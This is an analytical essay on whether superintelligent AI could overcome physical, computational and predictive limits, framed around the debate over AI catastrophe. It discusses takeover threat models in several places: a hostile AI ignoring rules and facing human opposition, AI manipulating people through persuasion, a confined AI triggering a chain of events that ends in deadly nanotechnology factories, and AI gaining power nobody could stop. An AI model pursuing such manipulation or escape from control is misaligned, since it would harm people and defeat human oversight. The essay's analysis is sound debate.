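# Can Greater Intelligence Overcome Physical Constraints? Feedback, Opponents and the Case for AI Catastrophe

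## What does it mean to say that intelligence works within constraints?

A chemist who has found the best route to a new drug still has to wait for the reaction to finish. A two-day reaction takes two days whether a Nobel laureate or a first-year student runs it. But the laureate picks a reaction that works, wastes fewer attempts and learns more from each result. She may also notice that a different catalyst would cut the time to an hour.

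People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over which part of that story matters more. Their subject is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sceptics stress the waiting. A superintelligence would search faster and exploit openings better, they argue, but it would still have to wait for results, obey physics and face others who respond to what it does. Capability-growth advocates argue that AI ability will keep rising far past human level and that this will bring great power over the world. They stress the catalyst: most constraints are limits of present technology, and intelligence has always relaxed those. The stakes are high because of the catastrophe argument, which holds that building superintelligence with present methods would probably end in human extinction or permanent loss of control. (The blogger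 Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), are among the latest to fight over it.)

### Intelligence, knowledge, resources and power

In this dispute, intelligence means skill at finding actions that achieve goals. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar definition in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity across many domains. The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure that adds up an agent's scores on every computable problem. Each problem has a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simple problems count most. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blogger called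 Kaura sees little practical use for a sum with so many irrelevant terms, and counts only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the actual world, which are the skills this dispute is about.

This definition of intelligence leaves out knowledge, resources and power. The chemist has knowledge because she has read the literature, and her resources include a laboratory, reagents, a budget and assistants. She may also have some power, which is the ability to bring outcomes about, including outcomes that other people oppose. Someone can easily have some of these four things without the others. A brilliant chemist in a prison cell has intelligence and knowledge but can't synthesise anything. Her imprisonment is a constraint, meaning something that, whatever the agent does, puts some outcomes out of reach or sets a minimum on the time or resources needed to reach them.

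In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Their scepticism rests partly on the separation of capability from power, and they attribute human power to tools rather than to raw intelligence. Intelligence made those tools, as a defender of the concept will point out, but it also needed materials, many failed prototypes and thousands of years.

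This distinction also matters for reading Amodei. What he calls "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It also runs as millions of copies, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, uses the internet, orders materials and directs experiments. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026. Only the problem-solving is intelligence in the narrow sense, while the copies and the chips they run on are resources. A forecast of what such a system could do covers all of these together, so a sceptic who replies that "mere intelligence" could not do it is not addressing the forecast.

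### Three ways to dissolve a constraint

Talk of intelligence "dissolving" constraints covers three different feats, and the chemist could attempt each of them.

She could try to break the constraint, which would mean having the product before the molecules have reacted. Nobody can do that. She could route around it, by choosing a synthesis with no slow step, or by running twenty variants side by side so that one wait brings twenty answers. The slow reaction stays as slow as it was; she has stopped depending on it. Or she could loosen the constraint by building something new. A better catalyst lowers the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross, and the same reaction finishes in an hour. (Catalysts have a limit of their own. They hurry a reaction towards its equilibrium and cannot move the equilibrium, so a reaction that stops at a yield of sixty per cent will stop there with the catalyst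 as well, unless the chemist changes the conditions.)

A hard limit follows from physical law or mathematics, so no system can pass it, although people can be wrong about which limits are hard. A relaxable constraint comes from present tools, resources or institutions, and better technology or organisation could loosen it. It is often easy to work around a hard limit without breaking it. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, so traders who want prices sooner put their computers close to the exchange.

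Aircraft show how much of the disagreement can be about wording. A large airliner weighs hundreds of tonnes, and gravity pulls on it in the air as it does on the runway. It stays up because its wings push air downwards, which uses fuel throughout the flight. One person concludes that intelligence overcame gravity, while another concludes that the engineers worked within it. They agree about the weight, the lift, the fuel use and what would happen without the wings. To find a disagreement about facts, we have to ask how soon a much cleverer engineer could have built the aeroplane, from what materials, and after how many crashes.

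The word "magic" causes the same trouble. Expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* grants that no intelligence can override the fundamental laws of physics. It then gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph of nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia. Most people would have called that impossible, though it broke no physical law. The example is good evidence that people set hard limits too low, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the photograph presumably held some clue for a trained eye, and many problems don't. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also accepts that known physical laws will bind a superintelligence, and concludes that its inventions may therefore look familiar.

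### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's essay offers a better vocabulary than "magic" by borrowing the economic idea of marginal returns. The marginal return to labour, land or capital is how much more output one more unit of it produces when everything else stays fixed. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If every sortie takes one of each, a force with ten planes gains a sortie from its tenth pilot but nothing from an eleventh. Amodei proposes asking how much more an agent achieves, and on what timescale, when its intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. The answer will vary by task, because tasks differ in what else they need. He names five factors that limit intelligence or complement it.

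| Limiting factor | Amodei's examples | Hard or relaxable? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed; hardware and communication with people take time; many experiments have to run in sequence | Mixed: some least time may remain, but better methods could cut much of the present wait |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Mostly relaxable, by building the instrument that collects the data |
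| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity | Mostly hard, where the goal is long-range prediction |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, clinical-trial rules, habits, the behaviour of governments | Relaxable, often slowly |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light; pudding does not unstir; erasing a bit takes a minimum of energy | Hard |

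Amodei treats physical laws as absolute but thinks many other constraints can be overcome with time. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn, physicists might build the bigger accelerator, and governments might improve the system of clinical trials. He expects these other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence to find ways around more and more of them, though they never vanish entirely. Extra intelligence can help design whatever is scarce, so it differs from the extra pilots in the air-force comparison, who do not build planes.

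Some of the rows are hard to classify. Amodei lists the number of transistors per square centimetre under physical laws, but the density at which chips become unreliable depends partly on how engineers build transistors. On speed, he says only that a large project such as a cancer cure "may have an irreducible minimum" of time. He does not say how long that minimum is, and for most projects nobody knows.

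In the row on humans, Amodei is describing an AI that does not want to break laws or harm people. An AI without such scruples could ignore the clinical-trial rules, and he notes that this brings the discussion back to risk. But some of the people who wrote the rules would fight back, so a hostile AI would face opposition instead of regulation. That constraint need not be smaller, although slow institutions might make poor opponents. Amodei has since complained, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions dealing with AI resemble Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

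To judge whether intelligence is the scarce factor in a field, Amodei looks at how discoveries came about. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. They had the raw material but lacked the idea. He also observes that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck or long experiments. From such cases he infers that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. But this inference relies on successes, and ideas that looked just as good but failed in the laboratory are less well recorded. Those failures would show how much testing a good idea needs.

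Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the other factors will keep limiting what the extra intelligence achieves. In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked how anyone could be sure there is no way to speed up or circumvent these bottlenecks, given that AI would bring many times more intellectual labour to a topic than civilisation has ever spent on one. This is a fair reply to someone who treats the five factors as fixed, but Amodei doesn't. Being unable to show that a bottleneck is permanent also doesn't mean that it will disappear soon.

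### From Good's explosion to Kelly's "thinkism"

The advocates' side of this argument goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Vernor Vinge quotes his reasoning in *Technological Singularity*. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

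Good was wrong about the date. His deduction has held up better, but "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises establish that the machine would be a better designer. They imply an explosion only if the next machine is held back by design rather than by the supply of chips, electricity or the time needed for testing.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized that gap in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He was responding to a scenario then in circulation, in which a new superhuman AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out protein folding for artificial proteins a few hours later, emails orders to peptide laboratories, and two days after that receives the parts of a nanotechnology workshop by courier. Kelly thought "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argued that the scenario confuses intelligence with work,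 and used "thinkism" to mean the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking about them cleverly enough. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider, and nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell.

Kelly thought a smarter-than-human machine was possible, perhaps well before 2045, and expected it to speed up science. How much waiting for experiments would still slow science down is a separate and partly quantitative question. One step of the scenario he mocked has since more or less happened. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins well enough that its makers won a Nobel Prize. It learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

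In a longer essay for the online magazine Backchannel, Kelly (2017) expanded his criticism into five claims. First, intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing (a squirrel remembers thousands of acorn sites, which no human could). Second, neither human minds nor AIs are general-purpose, because specialists will outperform a mind that does everything. Third, copying human thought in another material will cost too much. Fourth, no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and humans may already be at or near the top. Fifth, intelligence is only one factor in progress, which repeats his argument against thinkism. He added that a simulation runs faster than the thing it models only because it leaves something out, so someone still has to check it against the real thing at the real thing's pace.

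Parts of Kelly's argument are now out of date. Kelly could find no evidence that AI was improving exponentially by any measure. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), by the philosopher Dan Williams, cites such evidence. The length of certain software tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people, has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Kelly also guessed that humans may be near the top, which would leave little headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible. That guess now looks poor in mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove since 1859. But a proof doesn't require experiments with colliders or cell cultures, so the result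 hardly affects Kelly's last claim.

Kaura's "no free lunches" essay replies to Kelly and to Erik Hoel, who had turned Kelly's remark about specialists into the principle that a mind must lose in one skill to gain in another. The name comes from a theorem that no search method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Real problems are a small and highly patterned subset of those, so one mind could still beat another at nearly everything that matters. Kaura accepts that trade-offs exist but argues that human brains made many of theirs for benefits a machine doesn't need. Brains have to run on little energy, shed heat and fit through a birth canal. Their neurons are already close to the size at which random misfiring would drown out the signal. Evolution also selected them for getting along in a group and leaving descendants, which take different skills from large-scale engineering.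 A designed system could drop these requirements and use the freed resources for reasoning. Kaura adds that human mental abilities mostly rise and fall together, which is hard to reconcile with Hoel's principle.

This argument convincingly answers the claim that human brains mark the ceiling, but it is a much weaker answer to the charge of thinkism. Kaura concedes that raw materials and the slowness of the physical world could be the main limit on a young superintelligence, then sets the issue aside by assuming that the AI has somehow got what it needs. Towards the end, Kaura justifies this assumption by arguing that people want help with hard problems, so they will give a useful AI data, tools and eventually control. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about what people will do, and the trade-offs in brains are not evidence for it.

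### Two theses

Few careful writers on either side now hold the positions that their opponents attack. Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, thinks their arguments show at most that advocates are wrong about the speed and scale of change, and thinks the strongest of these arguments do not dispute its direction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades. The pseudonymous essayist vizierprime, in *The Empire Fallacy*, calls intelligence a "throughput amplifier" whose decisions must still be carried out through energy, factories, logistics, law and force, but accepts that a fast-improving AI could do a great deal of damage in the process.

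Sceptics argue that intelligence helps an agent find better actions, but each action still takes time and materials and provokes a response from those it affects. The more intelligent the agent is, the more these other factors limit its pace, and loosening those limits is itself slow physical work. They conclude that even a very large lead in intelligence would speed up an agent's progress without letting it dominate everyone else.

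Capability-growth advocates hold that human ability lies far below the hard limits, because evolution built brains with limited resources and for other purposes. They argue that nearly every practical constraint can be relaxed, and that people have so far done this by using their intelligence. A superintelligence running as millions of fast copies would find shorter experiments, workarounds and new tools sooner than people could, and might gain enough power from them that nobody could stop it.

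## Which limits bind every mind, however intelligent?

The advocates' case rests partly on the gap between the hard limits and what people and present machines can do. Physicists have estimated that this gap is enormous for computing power. For predicting events and finding the best solution to a problem, the gap is sometimes much smaller, and a great deal of extra computing power improves the results only a little.

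### Physical limits on computing

The speed of light already limits the design of computer chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light in a vacuum travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. A machine whose parts must exchange signals at every step therefore has to be small. Signal speed limits brains much more tightly. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes roughly 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long, while light travels 450 kilometres in the same time.

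Computers also need energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but they aim only for the right order of magnitude.) The MIT engineer Seth Lloyd explains why erasure releases heat in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The microscopic laws of motion never destroy information, so a bit erased from a computer's memory ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

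A modern chip uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit arithmetic operation, enough to erase fifty million bits at Landauer's minimum. Today's chips, which use a technology called CMOS, could close only part of that gap. To hold a bit reliably against thermal noise, a transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the minimum energy. Even a very simple four-bit operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors, and the chip must also charge the wires between them, which probably takes more energy than the switching. Taking these energy requirements together, Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips will reach that limit in about two decades.

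Engineers could relax this limit on CMOS by changing the design. Ho and colleagues left out reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any computation without erasing anything. Real computers still couldn't avoid the limit completely, because they make errors, and removing errors means erasing bits.

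Lloyd calculated how powerful a computer could be if only the laws of physics limited it. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd applied this limit to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and computes with all the energy in its mass. By E = mc², it has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one gets less energy and runs proportionally slower. The laptop's memory can hold at most S/(k ln 2) bits, or about 2 × 10³¹, where k is Boltzmann's constant and S is the laptop's maximum entropy, a measure of how many different states it could be in.

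Nobody is going to build Lloyd's laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at several hundred million degrees, and just removing its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off. For ordinary matter, with a bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's estimate is 10⁴⁰ operations per second. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, lowers his absolute bound by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a billion for strictly sequential work. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than twenty orders of magnitude below even these tighter bounds.

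Brains are harder to place on this scale. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second. The highest comes from modelling the random motion of molecules. It exceeds the 10⁴⁰ that Lloyd thinks a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform, so it must measure the work of simulating a brain in extreme detail rather than the computation the brain does. In an informal poll, most neuroscientists put the answer between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵, and even 10²⁵ is a million billion times less than Lloyd's figure.

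Researchers disagree about whether brains have already reached the energy limit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that the human brain uses only 1.26 times its Landauer minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that blowflies use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each bit of visual information, about 17 million times the minimum. The human estimate comes from a model that treats each new stretch of a neuron's electrical signal as an erasure of the last one, so it depends on how many bits the modellers assign to a neuron. The blowfly figure covers only one task in one insect, but it is better evidence because it comes from measurements, and it suggests that evolution left a lot of room for improvement here too.

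The advocates are right that brains and chips are both far from physical limits. But an agent with a thousand times more computing power will not always achieve much more.

### Why chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes, because the gap between them grows exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ₀, the error after time t is about δ₀ multiplied by e to the power λt. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after a time of about

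T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Better measurement reduces the initial error δ₀, but the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ₀. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by 6.9/λ, where λ is the rate at which errors grow, and extending it by the same amount again takes another thousandfold improvement.

In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, works through the example of a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 centimetres.

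The ball usually hits a disk a little off centre. The offset b determines the angle θ at which the ball strikes the surface, through b = R sin θ. If the ball starts a tiny distance db to one side, this angle changes by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Since a ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, its new direction differs by 2dθ. The ball then travels at least the distance L to the next disk, where the two possible paths are at least 2L dθ apart, which is never less than (2L/R) db. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

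Suppose a player launches the ball with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the middle might miss it. To predict a thirteenth bounce equally well, the player would need five times the precision. Predicting 24 bounces would require an initial error no larger than 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, thousands of times smaller than a proton.

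The limit for any intelligence is about 22 bounces, rather than the 12 Heninger argues for. Heninger's figure assumes that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But the quantum limit depends on mass, and for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second it begins to matter only near 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Gravitational-wave detectors already register smaller movements than that in their mirrors. This ten-million-fold gain in precision adds only ten bounces.

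The same thing happens in the atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the limit of useful weather forecasts at about ten days, and meteorologists often say two weeks. Beyond that, the average weather for the time of year is a better guide than a forecast. Such averages often stay predictable when particular events do not, and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed.

### Controlling what one can't predict

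Good pinball players do not need to predict 12 bounces. Heninger writes that professionals keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on a flipper, steady it, and aim for a ramp that scores points and brings it back. His calculation limits only prediction and gives no maximum score, though he concludes that "there is a ceiling on your abilities" in chaotic systems.

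An agent can also correct errors as they arise. Suppose a camera locates the ball after every bounce and an electromagnet nudges it back on course. An error of two millimetres grows to one centimetre by the next bounce, so the system has to be accurate to two millimetres each time to keep the ball within a centimetre of its planned path. Existing equipment can do this for a thousand bounces. Controllers in experimental fusion reactors similarly hold a turbulent plasma in place by adjusting magnets many times a second. In some cases control needs no forecast at all. For example, a pendulum will stand upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

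Critics of the pinball argument are right to separate the difficulty of predicting a system from the difficulty of controlling it. Sensitivity to small disturbances even helps a controller, because a small push in the right place has a large effect.

Control has requirements of its own, though. The agent has to notice an error and correct it before the error outgrows the available push. This takes sensors, something to push with, and enough feedback speed, which means how soon an agent learns the result of an action and can use it to choose the next one. A pinball player has all of these. Someone who wants to steer a hurricane has satellites but nothing strong enough to push with. AI Impacts mentions that people can influence weather a little by seeding clouds, and adds that anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their actions every day as the errors grew. (Other people may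 be pushing as well, and in a different direction.)

Chaos rules out plans that an agent sets in motion and then leaves alone for a long time. In an example AI Impacts takes from stories about AI, a confined AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and after a long chain of consequences somebody builds factories for deadly nanotechnology. No intelligence could foresee that chain, but an AI wouldn't need to if it could watch what happened and adjust, as people already do with most of their plans.

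AI Impacts also applies chaos to persuasion. In some networks of neurons, small errors grow large in under a second, so even an extremely detailed simulation of someone's brain might soon diverge from the real one. An AI then couldn't find the right words by rehearsing a conversation on an exact copy of the person. AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear, but this follows only if manipulation requires an exact copy. Swindlers succeed using rough rules about what people want and fear, and an AI could learn better rules from many more conversations. The argument does count against perfect control of a person, but most versions of the catastrophe argument require much less control than that.

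### Problems that take too long to solve

Even with perfect information and no chaos, an agent may run out of time to find the answer. Suppose an engineer has a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The engineer has to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, and many practical problems in scheduling and chip design can be restated as 3-SAT problems.

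The engineer could try every setting, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Because of this doubling, physical limits on computing matter less than one might expect. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the whole universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. The table is based on the generous assumption that a computer can test one setting per operation.

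| Computer | Operations per second | Switches it could search exhaustively |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip | About 10¹⁵ | About 75 in a year |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd's estimate) | About 10⁴⁰ | About 158 in a year |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | About 193 in a year |
| The whole universe | 10¹²⁰ in total | About 399 over its whole history |

The ultimate laptop is more than 10³⁵ times faster than the chip, but it can handle fewer than 120 extra switches. Solving large puzzles requires a better method than trying every combination, and intelligence could help find one if it exists.

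Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². The class P contains the problems that a fast method can solve. NP contains the problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution, as with the switches, where checking a setting against the rules is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP, and 3-SAT is one such problem. Although nobody has proved it, nearly all experts believe that P and NP are different (P ≠ NP), which would mean that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists.

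An agent that cannot find the best solution might settle for one that is nearly as good, but this may not make the problem much easier. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, says roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

In a unique game, every variable takes one of k values, and every rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies all the rules, a player can find it easily: choose a value for one variable, follow the links, and start again with another value if they lead to a contradiction. The trouble starts when even the best assignment breaks a few rules. Then a wrong turn and an unavoidable broken rule look alike. Khot conjectured that, if k is large enough,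 it is NP-hard to tell games in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold together from games in which at most 1 per cent can. (He conjectured the same for percentages as close to 100 and to 0 as one likes.)

One of OpenAI's unreleased models produced a proof of the conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026 along with a version verified by the proof checker Lean. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, the standard technique of semidefinite programming already gives the best approximation that any fast method can guarantee for a wide range of optimisation problems, and that doing even slightly better is NP-hard.

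One example is the problem of dividing a large group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. If P ≠ NP and the unique games conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee 88 per cent for every group, so even a superintelligence could barely improve on the 1995 guarantee.

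The words "for every group" matter a great deal. The theorem is about the worst case: for any fast method, some inputs exist on which it does no better than 87.8 per cent. They may be strange inputs that nobody meets in practice. 3-SAT is NP-hard as well, yet engineers routinely solve instances with very large numbers of switches, because real circuits have structure that a good program can exploit. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in some simplified models, and AlphaFold still does it well for most natural proteins, which evolution selected partly because they fold reliably. Nor does worst-case hardness imply that typical cases are hard. Encryption needs typical cases to be hard, so cryptographers have to assume more than P ≠ NP. (An intruder could also leave the mathematics alone and steal the password.)

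This kind of hardness applies to people as much as to machines. It limits what anyone can guarantee, but one agent can still find much better solutions than another to the problems that come up in practice.

Some supposed limits have also turned out to be false. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that satisfiability puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and researchers used it for decades to argue that other problems were hard. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published a refutation by its own model the next day. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. This is still too slow to settle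 whether P equals NP.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method still amounts to trying every possible solution whenever the puzzle has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the method doesn't help engineers. Aaronson lists a similar case from OpenAI's October release. For half a century nobody had multiplied two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. The new method takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, "give or take some 9's". Both cases support the advocates' suspicion that people mistake the limits of their own ideas for hard limits. They also show that an AI can break a famous barrier without enabling anyone to do more in practice.

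The Unique Games proof is evidence of headroom, in mathematics at least. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for many years, told Aaronson, her husband, that the model's construction was "some alien craziness". But people could learn to understand the proof even though they had failed to find it. About a month later, as Aaronson noted in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she gave a three-hour talk explaining the construction and how it gets around the obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts.

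### Headroom in forecasting

AI Impacts uses three games to show that the room for improving on human performance varies. Tic-tac-toe leaves none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. There is plenty in chess, where computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan more than a few bounces ahead. Forecasting wars and elections could resemble either chess or pinball.

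In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on geopolitical events. They argued that forecasts of such events contain a lot of error from chance that no forecaster can remove, and that skilled people are already close to that minimum.

A little algebra makes the claim precise. Suppose an event has probability p, a forecaster announces q, and the score is the squared difference between q and what happens (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). The average error is then

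p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Greater skill can reduce only (p − q)², the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, even a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who says 60 per cent has an average squared error of 0.22, only 0.01 more.

But the probability p depends on what the forecaster knows. A spectator can only give a coin toss even odds, but someone with a high-speed camera that measures the spin in mid-air can do better. A forecaster who has read every local newspaper in a country, or who understands its army better, may likewise be able to justifiably raise a forecast from 70 per cent to 95, which lowers p(1 − p) from 0.21 to about 0.05. The floor that Narayanan and Kapoor describe applies to people with a given amount of information and insight, and they have no independent measurement of how low it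 could be for others.

The forecasting platform Metaculus provides the best test so far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year earlier. The news agency AFP reported that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

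Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held, since a tie is not a meaningful win. The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison because luck helps decide who comes first in a large field. Their reason for the prediction is harder to judge. If skilled people are already close to the limit, AI systems should catch up and then stop improving, which fits two seasons of near-equality. But those seasons would look the same if AI systems were still improving and were just now passing the human level. Chess programs kept improving long after they had passed the best humans. The gap closed fast enough that further improvement seems more likely than not, but two seasons are too few to tell.

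A more direct test than waiting would be to average the two teams' forecasts and see whether the average beats both. If it did, each team must have missed something the other knew, so neither could have been at the floor.

AI has surpassed older methods of weather forecasting. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. According to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, its five-day predictions of storm paths were up to 30 per cent better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through early September of the 2026 season, but it only matched them on storm strength. The model learned from past weather records and has no observations that forecasters lack, so much of the gain must come from making better use of existing data. Forecasters had more room to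 improve than their long experience might have suggested.

An extra day of warning about dangerous weather can save many lives, but chaos makes each further day harder to gain. Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead it is possible to forecast because they have equations for the atmosphere and can measure how fast errors grow in it. Nobody has such equations for a coup or an election, so any claim about how close human forecasters are to the limit in politics is, for now, a guess.

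## How much can be learned by thinking alone?

If old weather records could yield better hurricane forecasts, people may have overlooked just as much in their other data. In that case, a superintelligence could learn a great deal by thinking harder about old evidence, and would need fewer experiments than Kelly supposes.

### The apple and the webcam

The best-known version of this idea is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who became one of the most prominent defenders of the catastrophe argument. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars all over the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one each second, timed so that only observers on Earth see a regular sequence. People record each star as a 1 or a 0, and after a month and a half they have about four million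 bits, which turn out to form a grid.

Physicists study the grid for years, and their best guess is that it is a flat picture of objects from a universe with five dimensions of space. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and a third ten years after that. By then the physicists have worked out much of that universe's physics. The grids are frames of a video sent by aliens who live very slowly, are not especially clever, and don't realize how much the video reveals.

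Yudkowsky then applies the lesson to AI. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time) as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He says it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass. He adds that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", so he is claiming that the AI would think of the theory and take it seriously, not that it would know the theory to be true.

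Three frames are the fewest that could show the effect of gravity. Two frames give the apple's speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing. At thirty frames a second, the apple falls about a centimetre further in the second interval than in the first.

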